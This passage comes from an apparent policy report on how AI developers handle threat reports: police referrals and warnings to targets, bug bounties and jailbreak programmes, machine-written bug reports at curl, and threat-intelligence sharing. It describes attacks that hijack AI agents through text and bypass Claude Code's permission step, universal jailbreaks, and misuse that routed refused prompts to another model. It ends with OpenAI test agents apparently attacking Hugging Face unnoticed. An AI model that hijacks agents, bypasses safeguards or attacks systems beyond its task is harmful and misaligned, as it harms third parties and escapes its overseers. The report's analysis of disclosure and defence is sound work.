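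It is also uncertain how far it applies to chatbots. A violent man who avoids therapy loses a trained person who might have changed his mind. If he avoids ChatGPT, he may lose little, or he may turn to a model on his own computer that encourages him and no company can monitor. Van Rootselaar's reported switch to another AI model suggests that some users leave when they dislike a chatbot's replies, though she left over cautious replies, not fear of the police. OpenAI could learn more by checking whether users talk less about suicide or violent thoughts after an arrest makes the news.

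Surveillance is the most fundamental worry. *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (The New York Times, 2026) cites a critic who argues that a legal duty could turn companies' current practices into unreasonable searches that violate the US Constitution. The reasoning is that the Constitution restricts government searches, and a company legally required to search its users' messages may count as the government's agent. Courts could then throw out the evidence, and a guilty person might go free.

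American law on child abuse images offers a way around this problem. It requires online services to report these images when they know about them, but doesn't require them to look for them. A duty to warn could work the same way and begin only when a person at the company has read a credible threat. This would suit external reports well, because the reporter brings the danger to the company's attention, so nobody has to scan millions of innocent conversations. But a company could escape the duty by not reading its reports, so lawmakers would also have to require companies to review any report that describes a threat to someone's life.

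### When police receive more than they can sort

Mike German, a former FBI agent, told The New York Times that police can do little with reports that aren't timely, relevant and actionable. The best evidence for his point comes from the CyberTipline, the American system for reporting child sexual exploitation online. Companies send their reports to NCMEC, which reviews them and passes them to police. The CyberTipline received more than 36 million reports in 2023.

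Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed police, NCMEC employees and staff at online platforms for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024). They found that officers were overwhelmed by the number of reports and, more importantly, could not tell which ones to investigate first. Two reports might each contain one image and one username, even though one concerned a person who had shared a picture in outrage and the other someone who was abusing a child at home. Many companies left out details that would have helped officers tell such cases apart.

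American police can also be delayed if a company doesn't indicate that one of its staff has viewed a file, because they may then need a warrant to open it. Companies that rely on software to make their reports save staff time but may create more work for the police.

AI developers already add to this load. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, more than 300 times as many per month as its referrals over violence in the third quarter. The comparison exaggerates the number of people involved, because OpenAI may send several reports about one user or image, including supplements to earlier reports. But an officer still has to work out that those reports belong together.

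Referrals over violence are nowhere near that scale, and the system could probably absorb more of them, though not an unlimited number. Suppose a developer makes 200 referrals a quarter, 100 of which concern a real danger, and police investigate all of them. Politicians then demand a lower threshold, and the developer makes 5,000 referrals a quarter, 150 of which are real. If police can investigate only 1,000 and can't tell which are serious, they will reach about 30 of the real ones, 70 fewer than before, even though the developer has detected 50 more.

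This is why the first section's rule, which compares the harm a measure prevents with the harm it does if the report is false, gives too low a threshold for referrals when used alone. Suppose a murder is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken police visit, and a visit prevents one murder in ten. The expected benefit of visiting a dangerous person is then 100 times the harm of a mistaken visit, so the police should visit anyone with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. Among people just above that threshold, about 99 of every 100 visits would be mistaken, and the officers making them would be unavailable for better leads. The Canadian ministers who wanted more referrals were thinking about one case that we now know was real, but a threshold also has to work for the thousands of cases that look like it.

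Police could handle more referrals if the referrals were better. A useful referral would include the user's likely location, the most worrying messages with their dates, any identifiable target, what staff could not establish, and the phone number of someone who can answer questions at night. It should go to a police force that covers the user's location, since the referral from California to rural Brazil passed through two national governments. Developers should also ask what happened afterwards. If police in one country receive 40 referrals and find nothing in any of them, the developer's reviewers are probably misreading something, perhaps the local slang.

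### Telling the person in danger

Poddar's psychologist told the police, but nothing done after that protected Tarasoff. She might have lived if somebody had warned her too. OpenAI's public policy covers contacting the police, parents and, for adult users who choose one, a trusted contact, but it doesn't mention contacting the person a user has threatened.

Sometimes the person in danger is a parent. The first people to die in the Tumbler Ridge attack were the attacker's mother and brother. In July 2026, OpenAI began telling parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). An alert could lead a parent to lock away a gun or take the child to a doctor, but it could also start a confrontation at home. Staff who have read threats against the family should not leave the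 alert to an automated system.

The police are usually the right people to warn a target. They can confirm the person's identity, reach them without using an email account that a stalker may be reading, and offer protection. When British police learn of a real and immediate threat to someone's life, an officer tells that person about the threat and how to stay safer, normally without revealing who made it or how the police know. Since 2015, American intelligence agencies have had a similar duty to warn people whom someone intends to kill, seriously injure or kidnap, and they too can give the warning while protecting their sources.

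A developer should warn the target directly only if the danger is imminent, the developer has a reliable way to reach her, and the police can't or won't warn her in time. If the police have taken the referral but won't confirm that they have told her, the developer should treat that as a failure to warn her. These conditions are strict because a stranger who learns from a chatbot company that someone may want to kill her could be afraid for years. They can be looser when the target made the report herself. The woman with the forty emails has already given the company an address and is already afraid of her former partner, so a message urging her to call the police would add little distress if it proved unnecessary.

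Unsettled law partly determines what the developer may tell her. The US Stored Communications Act restricts when communication services can reveal what their users write. They may tell a government body in an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury, but the Act has no matching exception for telling a private person. Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, though another court could disagree. European privacy law raises separate questions. The developer can avoid most of the legal risk by warning her without quoting anything the user wrote.

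A three-sentence message would often be enough. The developer could tell the woman that it has information suggesting she may be in danger, that she should contact the police now, and that the police can reach its emergency team by quoting a case number. The message wouldn't name the man, mention his chats or even confirm that he has an account. She would probably guess whom it concerns, but she had already guessed that before it arrived.

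For other targets, leaving out the name could be dangerous. A wife who hears only that "someone" has threatened her might ask her husband to stay home and protect her, when he is the one who made the threat. If a person can't stay safe without knowing whom to avoid, someone has to tell her, because her life matters more than his privacy. The police should be the ones to tell her if at all possible, because they can check the facts and be there when she hears it.

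Stalkers might also try to get information from such warnings. A man could claim that his former wife is threatening him, and wait to see whether the developer's reply suggests that she has mentioned him. To prevent this, the developer can send every reporter who describes a threat the same advice to contact the police, whether or not it has found an account. It should send the stronger message only when staff have found a threat in the chats and checked that the reporter is the person under threat.

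The table applies these suggestions to four versions of the woman's case.

| What staff find | Tell the police? | Tell her? |
|---|---|---|
| His chats contain a plan to attack her this weekend | Yes, by phone, at once | Yes, through the police, or directly if they can't reach her in time |
| His chats contain questions about her new address and her working hours, and a court has ordered him to stay away | Yes, the same day, with a copy of the order | Yes, urging her to contact the police and giving the case number |
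| His chats contain only insulting drafts of emails | Not unless she reports something more serious | General advice, and how to add new facts |
| They can't find his account | Not on this evidence | General advice, and a request for other addresses he uses |

The second row is the hardest. He may want her address so that his lawyer can send her papers, and he has threatened nobody. A classifier given only his questions would be unlikely to flag them, and a reviewer applying a strict test of imminent planning might dismiss them. Read alongside her report, they suggest that a man under a court order to stay away from her is trying to find her. The police can check the order within minutes and visit him to ask about it. If he turns out to have a lawyer and a good explanation, he will have had an unpleasant conversation and lost some privacy. Those are real harms, but small compared with what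 the visit might prevent.

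## What can bug bounties and flaw disclosure programmes handle?

A flaw report gives the developer something to fix, but usually no account to close and nobody to refer to the police. Software companies have long collected such reports through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting defects that fall within published rules. Google has run one since 2010. AI developers now run them too, mostly for defects in their websites and apps and much less for what their models write.

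### From submission to payment

Suppose a researcher finds that a chatbot's website lets her see the titles of strangers' conversations. She first checks the programme's scope, which lists the products it covers and the kinds of defect the company will pay for. She then submits a report, usually through a platform that runs bounties for many companies, such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. Anthropic, whose public programme is on HackerOne, promises to acknowledge reports within three business days.

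The company's staff then follow her steps to try to reproduce the defect. If her report isn't detailed enough for that, Anthropic pays nothing. Staff also check for duplicates, because Anthropic pays only the first person to report a defect, which gives her a reason to report quickly. It pays once for several defects with the same underlying cause, so she gains nothing by splitting one discovery into several reports.

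If the defect is real and new, staff rate its severity, which largely determines the payment. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays $30,000 for a critical defect of the best-paid type and $5,000 for a moderate one, but only a tenth of those amounts if the report is incomplete. Engineers then fix the defect, and the company and the researcher agree on when to publish it. Publishing early helps attackers, but if nobody ever publishes, users can't find out they were exposed and other companies can't check for the same mistake.

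Testing a company's systems can break the law or the company's terms of use, so bounty rules often include a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith.

### Why AI models fit the process badly

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time because it normally picks its words partly at random, whereas a defect in a website usually appears every time someone follows the same steps. If a prompt produces a dangerous answer 20% of the time, a reviewer who tries it three times has about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong, and one who tries it ten times still has an 11% chance.

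The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI launched in March covers attacks on AI agents, which act for a user by, for example, browsing the web. An attack that uses text to hijack someone else's agent qualifies only if it works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). This rule saves reviewers from investigating flukes, but it also excludes some serious flaws. An attack that works 10% of the time would still succeed against about 100 out of 1,000 people.

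Fixes are also less certain for AI models than for ordinary code. An engineer can correct a line of code and confirm that the defect is gone, but retraining a model may block one wording of a prompt while a close variant still works, or make the model refuse harmless requests. Companies sometimes make one broad repair instead of many small ones. In its May 2026 rules, Anthropic said it was working on such a repair for flaws that bypass the permission step in Claude Code, its programming tool. It warned that it would probably close new reports as duplicates if the repair would cover them. A researcher could therefore receive no payment for a real flaw that nobody had reported before.

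Companies also do not agree on how to rate severity. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give answers it is supposed to refuse. Some jailbreaks unlock only minor misbehaviour, while others unlock a wide range of dangerous help. Anthropic says there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, and has proposed its own. Microsoft rates the severity of security flaws in its AI systems, but it classifies problems with generated content only as in or out of scope for investigation. Without a severity rating, staff have little basis for setting a payment or a deadline.

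One flaw may also affect several developers. Longpre and Appel call such flaws "transferable" in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, because a weakness in one system often exists in similar ones. A bounty gives the researcher a reason to tell one company, but the others may hear nothing. Deciding where to report a flaw is harder when one company builds a product on another's model. Microsoft asks researchers to report flaws in an OpenAI model directly to OpenAI, but someone testing Copilot from outside may not be able to tell whether the fault is in the model or in Microsoft's software around it.

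### Four developers' programmes

| Company | What it pays for | What it excludes, and where that goes | Maximum reward | Secrecy terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security defects; hijacked or harmful agents; leaks of its confidential information; ways around bans; selected biology jailbreaks | Most other jailbreaks, though private campaigns take some | $100,000 for security, $7,500 for safety, $50,000 for biology | Non-disclosure agreement for biology; otherwise unclear |
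| Anthropic | Security defects in its code and infrastructure | Jailbreaks, harmful content and false answers go to a separate email address | None stated in the public rules | Silence, even about a flaw's existence, until Anthropic confirms in writing |
| Google | Attacks that alter a victim's account, leak data or steal a model | Jailbreaks and other content problems go to reporting tools inside each product | $20,000 or $30,000, depending on the source | Unclear |
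| Microsoft | Security defects in Copilot rated moderate or worse | Content problems go to the same portal, unpaid, as "AI derived harm" | $30,000, or more at its discretion | Researchers must coordinate publication with Microsoft |

All four companies accept reports of unsafe model behaviour through some channel, but they rarely pay for them. OpenAI pays up to $100,000 for a security flaw, according to DIGIT, but only up to $7,500 for a safety flaw, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. It may reward a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix, but it won't pay for a jailbreak that makes ChatGPT rude or produces facts anyone could find with a search engine. Google said in a statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* that it doesn't believe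 a reward programme is "the right format" for problems with content. (SecurityWeek's title puts Google's maximum reward at $20,000, but TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* puts it at $30,000.)

Biological weapons are the main exception. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its top reward to $50,000 for a "universal" jailbreak that defeats a preset biosafety test. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a system designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also invites security researchers to submit possible hacking-related jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model. A fixed test lets a company treat a content problem more like an ordinary bug, because it has already decided which answers count as failures and how serious they are. Such a test would be much harder to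 write for harassment, because the same polite email can be harmless or part of a campaign.

Secrecy terms could stop researchers from telling other developers about flaws that their models share. Anthropic promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organisations, though its own rules set no deadline for the written confirmation that lets them publish. Microsoft may exclude people from its programme if they publish without coordinating with it. Researchers in OpenAI's biology programme sign a non-disclosure agreement. Depending on its wording, someone who defeats the test may be unable to warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

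None of the four bounties has a category for evidence that a particular person is misusing the system. OpenAI's comes closest, because a researcher who shows that anyone can get back in after a ban may earn a reward. But it doesn't cover a mother who knows that one banned user has opened a new account, since she has no defect to submit. OpenAI missed such an account before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Microsoft's security team can't accept reports of AI-generated child abuse material, and directs people to the tools inside its products or its "Report a Concern" page.

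### What the programmes have published

Google paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. About 5% of that ($890,000) was for AI flaws, according to heise's *Google*. Nearly half of the AI money came from a single event in Tokyo, where invited researchers filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000, an average of more than $5,000 per report. The event suggests that researchers can find many flaws quickly when a company invites the right people and pays them.

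Microsoft paid more than $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports across all its products in the year to June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. OpenAI rewarded 209 submissions, about two a week, in the first two years of its security bounty, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*.

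These totals leave out rejected reports, so they don't show what share of reports was valid. That share was 32% in 2025 for Google's programme for open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse), which rewarded 62 of 192 reports. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, but comparable figures for how long any of the four companies actually takes to reply are hard to find.

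### The Longpre proposals

Longpre and Appel's article summarises *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper they wrote with 32 others from fields including machine learning, law and security. The paper makes three proposals.

The first is a standard flaw report. The researcher would name the system, say when she tested it, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, identify the policy it violates, and add tags that help the developer set priorities. For a flaw in a model's answers, she would also say how often it appears. If it appeared in 17 of 50 attempts, a reviewer would know that failing to reproduce it in three tries proves little.

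The second is for every developer to run a disclosure programme that covers safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Researchers could report anonymously and still discuss the flaw with staff who are reproducing and fixing it, which an ordinary email address doesn't allow. Developers would also offer a safe harbour, because many companies' terms can be read as banning "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". Using a script to send the same prompt 50 times may count as automatic data collection.

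The third is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone who may need to act on it, including the developers of similar models, the companies that host them and the makers of apps that use them. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay.

Developers have since adopted parts of the second proposal, though possibly for their own reasons. OpenAI's safety bounty has a wider scope than its security bounty, and Microsoft accepts reports of content problems through its research portal. Anthropic's rules include a narrow safe harbour. Anthropic decides "in our sole determination" whether someone acted in good faith, and it promises not to take legal action but doesn't say whether it might close the person's account. It is also unclear whether the promise covers someone who tests for jailbreaks, since the rules put jailbreaks outside the programme.

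Progress on the other two is harder to see. Most of the reporting systems in the 2026 *FLARE-AI* survey still had no separate fields for details such as the model's version. Microsoft's October 2026 rules still leave researchers to report a flaw in OpenAI's model to OpenAI themselves.

One objection to the proposals is cost, since a wider scope brings more reports and every report takes staff time. But a developer can accept a report without paying a bounty for it, as Microsoft does with content problems. A shared centre could also save five developers from each investigating the same flaw.

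Another problem is noise, because people would report any answer they disliked. AI developers have an advantage over other software companies, because a program can run a reported prompt 50 times and count the bad answers before any person reads the report. The count depends on how accurately the program identifies bad answers, so staff would still have to check the borderline ones.

The risk of spreading harmful methods is harder to address. A centre that held working jailbreaks for every major model would attract thieves, and each company that received a report could leak it. Delaying publication, as Longpre and Appel propose, doesn't prevent leaks. The centre could reduce the risk by running the test itself and sending the details only to developers whose models fail it. Even that may be too risky for biological weapons, where one leaked method could do enormous harm, and reporting directly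 to each developer would be safer. A prompt that makes chatbots write biased job references needs much less protection.

### Machine-written reports at curl

Writing a plausible flaw report used to take hours or days, which kept the number of bad reports down. With AI, it takes almost no work. The best-documented case is curl, an open-source program for transferring data that runs in up to 30 billion devices and services. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a talk by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. About one in six reports used to describe a real security flaw, but by early 2026 only one in 20 or 30 did. One report from May 2025 gave convincing but fake technical evidence of a flaw in a function that did not exist in curl.

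Stenberg's programme had received almost 600 reports in six years, and someone from its team of seven first replied within an hour on average. To save it, he made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could return the next day with a new account. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, he stopped paying for reports. Rewards had ranged from $500 to $10,000, and he suspected that people were labelling every report "critical" in the hope of getting the top one. At the same time, he moved reports from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but he moved them back on 1 March, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *curl security moves again*.

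The invented reports then nearly vanished. By April, 15% to 16% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Better AI models seem a likelier main cause than the end of the rewards, though that may also have helped. Stenberg saw little change in the first days after he stopped paying, and people from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and Linux, told him they were seeing the same trend.

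Better reports made the team's work harder, because the volume had also doubled since 2025. Suppose curl received 100 reports over some period in 2025, four of them real. At the April 2026 rates, it would receive 200 in the same time, about 31 of them real. The team would have to read twice as many reports and fix nearly eight times as many vulnerabilities. By May, more than one report was arriving every day, and in *The pressure*, Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as writing that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours.

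In July, curl stopped taking vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. One person emailed him a report anyway, and he ignored it. He had feared a flood of reports when the month ended, but only seven arrived in the first week, and the team confirmed one of them, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. Reports arrived no faster than usual, so researchers had apparently not been saving them up. He didn't yet know whether attackers had found anything during the pause.

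Since 26 October, curl has handled less serious vulnerabilities in public so that anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them. Soon afterwards, an Anthropic service that scans open-source code sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the team agreed five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three weren't bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have made curl vulnerable. The scanner found real problems in 41 of 45 cases, but overstated how serious most of them were.

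Yet in September an Anthropic employee had used the same scanner to find one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. The curl team confirmed it within hours and shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six to get the fix out. If the team had refused all machine-written reports, it would have missed this vulnerability.

### Other remedies

*Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (CSO Online, 2026) reports that staff at Google's open-source programme were seeing invented explanations of how to trigger a flaw, and that the programme now demands stronger proof, such as reproduction with an automated testing tool. It has also temporarily stopped accepting reports about products, according to SecurityWeek. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid out more than $1.5 million for flaws in open-source software since 2012, paused submissions as well. Security Affairs' *Google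 Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* attributes the pause to an overwhelming number of AI-generated reports, while an explanation quoted in Briefly's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* is that people were finding flaws faster than projects could fix them. Requiring proof helps programmes deal with the AI-generated reports, but it doesn't help projects fix real flaws faster.

A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 per report and paying back $20 if the report is accepted. A reporter would need half of her reports accepted to break even. At curl's 2026 acceptance rate of about 15%, the average reporter would lose $7 per report, so the fee would discourage many honest researchers along with the careless ones. Curl usually can't screen reporters by reputation, because most of its reports come from people who have never written to the project before.

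Automated reproduction looks more promising, because it tests the report rather than the reporter. Anthropic requires a working demonstration with every submission, and may close machine-written reports that describe only a theoretical problem. A demonstration is no longer a sign of hard work, since AI can produce one with little effort, but it still proves that the defect exists. Stenberg's *Do excellent vulnerability reports* also asks for a demonstration, along with a first paragraph in which a human explains the problem in a few sentences. In his view, a reporter who can't write that paragraph doesn't yet understand the flaw well enough to report it.

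### Why a bounty can't replace an abuse desk

Suppose the woman with the forty emails believed that her former partner was using Claude, and found Anthropic's bounty before any other way to reach the company. Her report would be out of scope. Staff would have nothing to reproduce, because Claude may have worked as designed when it helped a man write a firm letter. If she wrote on a Friday evening, Anthropic could reply on Wednesday and still acknowledge her report within the time it promises. That is soon enough for most defects, but it would be too late if the man went to her house on Saturday.

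Other bounty rules would do harm if a company applied them to threats. Bounty programmes close a second report of the same defect as a duplicate because it adds little, but a second woman who reports the same man is a new witness and perhaps a new victim. Researchers must keep their findings confidential until the company agrees to publication, whereas a victim may need to show her report to the police that night. If a company paid $500 for each report that led it to close an account, people would file false reports of stalking to collect the money.

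The remedies for machine-written reports don't work well for reports of threats and misuse either. A fee would turn away people who can't afford it, and closing for a month would leave victims with nobody to write to. Requiring proof that software can check would exclude nearly all victims, because an event such as a man parking in a woman's street can't be reproduced like a software bug.

Reports will still reach the wrong team, so the teams need a way to exchange them. OpenAI already moves submissions between its safety and security bounties. It could also pass relevant ones to the staff who handle threats, and quickly screen all bounty submissions for danger to life, as other external reports need to be. The threat staff should also refer problems to the engineers. If three victims write that a banned man has come back, the staff should close his new accounts that day, and then ask the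 engineers how he keeps getting in.

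## How do threat reports pass between AI developers and other organisations?

People who misuse one company's AI model often use other companies' models too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with invented people. Claude wrote their messages, while models from other companies suggested replies for the studio's human workers and produced profile pictures. No developer could see the whole scheme from its own records.

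Closing an account may also send the user elsewhere. In another of Anthropic's cases, an operator let virologists use Claude from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, and programmed the service to send a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

AI developers exchange threat intelligence, which is information about who is attacking or misusing systems and how. They send it to one another, governments, outside investigators and sometimes the organisations under attack. They also publish some of it in threat reports, which collect case studies of misuse they have stopped.

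### How many published cases began with a tip?

The table covers 46 cases from three threat reports. A case counts as an outside tip if the developer credits somebody outside the company with the lead, and as internal detection if it credits its own classifiers or investigations. A case described only as "identified" or "detected" counts as neither, because a company can identify an account after a tip. The table leaves out Anthropic's cases about rival companies that trained their models on Claude's answers. It includes only the three cyber cases of the seven in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

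| Report and subject | Cases | Outside tip | Internal detection | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026: influence operations | 9 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Anthropic, September 2026: conventional weapons | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Anthropic, September 2026: biology | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Anthropic, September 2026: cyber operations, surveillance and scams | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| OpenAI, February 2026: scams, influence operations and recruitment | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
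| OpenAI, October 2025: cyber operations | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 46 | 3 | 12 | 31 |

Of the 15 cases whose origin is known, three (20%) started with a tip. The origin of the other 31 is unknown, so the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 74%. The table covers only two developers because case studies in which Google or Microsoft explains what first drew its attention are hard to find.

Even the 12 internal cases may not all have started inside Anthropic. Anthropic writes that it found several of them "as part of our internal investigations", but it also uses "internal investigation" for a case that began with a tip from OpenAI. Its *Threat Intelligence* page lists "intelligence partners" and open sources among the ways it first notices misuse, alongside its detection tools and enforcement team.

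Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported on just over 40 networks in 20 months, a tiny number compared with the accounts that a large developer closes. A company has reasons to publish cases that show its detection working, and it may be unable to credit a tip from an intelligence agency. It also can't publish cases it missed. The count therefore can't show how much a developer would lose by ignoring outside reports.

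All three tips came from organisations with their own investigators. Meta gave OpenAI the lead for a Russian-linked campaign about African politics, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about suspicious political posts in Kenya, and a group that investigates Russian mercenaries provided the third lead. No victim is credited with a tip in any of the 46 cases. Victims may still have sent useful reports about smaller cases, such as a man harassing his former partner, but a company is unlikely to include those in a report on spies and propagandists.

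### A radio station in Bangui

The third tip came from INPACT, whose project All Eyes on Wagner investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner. The project had reported that in 2017 Wagner created and funded Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the Central African Republic. After the tip, Anthropic began an internal review and found a Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, who was using Claude to produce the station's daily content.

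The outside investigators and Anthropic had different evidence. The investigators knew who was behind the station and independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. Anthropic could read the instructions to insert pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, the contracts requiring staff to be loyal to Russia, and the forged government documents. The station would have sounded local to listeners, and it would have been hard to prove who the user was from the chats alone.

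Anthropic removed the account and the organisation behind it, built automated detection for similar behaviour, and published the case in September 2026. It did not give dates for the tip or the ban, so readers can't calculate how long it took to act. Closing the account took away a writing tool, but the station could keep broadcasting.

Anthropic doesn't mention warning anyone in the Central African Republic. The operator kept files on opposition politicians and had asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, he switched to attributing claims to anonymous sources. The people he wanted to name may have been in danger. Anthropic may have had no safe way to reach them, and the local police would have been a poor choice to deliver a warning. INPACT might have known a journalist or human rights group that could pass one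 on. A developer that receives a tip like this should therefore also ask the sender to help notify victims.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic detected its best-known misuse case internally. In mid-September 2025, it noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be an espionage campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations worldwide and had broken into a few of them.

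Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out how large the campaign was. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. On 13 November, about two months after the first signal, it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*.

Anthropic wrote that it notified affected entities "as appropriate", but did not say how many. This could mean all of the roughly thirty targets or just the few that the group broke into. A warning would still be useful to an organisation whose defences held, because the same attackers may try again. A developer that has the list of targets should warn all of them unless a warning would put someone at risk, and should publish the number it warned.

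Finding the right person to warn is harder than finding the target's name, as Stock and colleagues found when they wrote to vulnerable websites. An unexpected email from an AI company about a break-in also looks a lot like a scam, so a phone call or a message through the national computer emergency response team is more likely to be taken seriously.

The organisation that receives the warning isn't always the only victim. In a 2026 case, criminals broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic says it contacted victims of the wider group behind the break-in, but doesn't say whether it contacted the customers or left that to the software company. A company that has just lost its customers' data may be slow to tell them, so the developer should at least ask when it plans to do so.

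A two-month delay before publication is reasonable if everyone who needs the information has already received it privately. Victims need time to repair their systems, and an early announcement could help the attackers hide evidence. But publication also reaches companies that nobody thought to contact. After Anthropic published a report on an influence operation in March 2025, OpenAI realised that the same actor was behind a network it had banned the year before. OpenAI credits Anthropic's "timely and detailed reporting" for the connection, which suggests that the two companies had not already matched their records privately.

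### Three ways to share

Companies can always call someone they know at another company. They have also built more formal arrangements, three of which are most relevant to AI developers.

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit supported by large AI developers. Its director, Meserole (2026), listed six members in testimony to the US Congress: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All the members have signed a voluntary agreement to share information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *Progress Update* lists three kinds of information that members share: flaws such as jailbreaks, threats to the models themselves, and signs that a model could help with large-scale harm such as a biological attack.

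Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) describes this agreement as narrow. "Threats" means attempts to break into or manipulate a model, which doesn't include a man using a chatbot in the ordinary way to write to his victim. The Kenyan posts that OpenAI told Anthropic about don't clearly fit any of the three subjects either, so OpenAI may have passed on that tip outside the agreement.

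The Frontier Model Forum publishes no figures on how fast its members share information. It describes incident reporting as one-way, usually from industry to an authority, within a set period after the incident. Its voluntary agreement appears to set no such deadline for warnings between members.

Older industries, such as banking, hospitals and information technology, have information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). Members typically pay a fee and exchange technical signs of an attack, such as an internet address the attackers used or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Software can share and block these within minutes. Members also label each item to show how widely recipients may share it. In July 2025, the White House proposed a similar centre for AI.

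The third arrangement is Lantern, which the Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched in 2023 so that platforms could warn one another about people who groom or exploit children. A groomer may meet a child in a game and then move the conversation to a private messaging app, so neither company sees enough to understand what is happening. Participants upload "signals", such as a username, an email address or the fingerprint of a known abuse image. In a trial before the launch, the file-hosting service MEGA gave Meta a set of links, which Meta investigated before removing more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts and pages.

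| | Frontier Model Forum | Sector centres (ISACs) | Lantern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Member companies; the Forum plans a trial with other frontier developers | Companies in the sector, usually for a fee | Companies that apply and meet the Tech Coalition's conditions |
| What they share | Model flaws, threats to models and dangerous capabilities | Technical signs of attacks, and advice | Signals about child sexual exploitation |
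| How fast | No published target | Minutes for automated feeds; longer for analysis | As soon as a company uploads a signal; each recipient then needs time to review it |
| Legal protection | Confidentiality terms between members | In the US, a 2015 law on sharing cyber threats, when in force | No general immunity of its own |
| Competition-law risk | Highest, because the members are direct rivals | Low for technical signs of attacks | Low if each company decides for itself |

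Competition law forbids rivals from making certain agreements about prices or customers. Two developers can normally tell each other that a group of accounts is writing scam messages, but if they agreed that neither would serve a particular customer, the customer could accuse them of organising a boycott. American competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause a problem, because the information is technical and doesn't reveal prices or business plans.

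Sharing reports is riskier when the suspected wrongdoer is itself an AI company. In a 2026 report, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. American developers have a good security reason to share information about this. But if they jointly decided which foreign companies could buy access, they would also be deciding which competitors could use their products. It is safer to share the evidence and let each company decide for itself.

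The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from certain lawsuits and competition claims when they share technical signs of a cyberattack, provided they first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. But Congress let the law lapse at the end of September 2025 and then revived it only temporarily, so a company has to check whether the protection is in force before relying on it. The law also provides no useful guidance on sharing a stalker's chats. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for "clearer frameworks and protections" for sharing, which suggests that legal uncertainty still deters some companies from doing so.

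### Hugging Face and the missing contact

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not intended the attack and did not know about it. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates when each company learned what had happened.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
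| 8 to 13 July | The main part of the attack takes place, with its peak from 11 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
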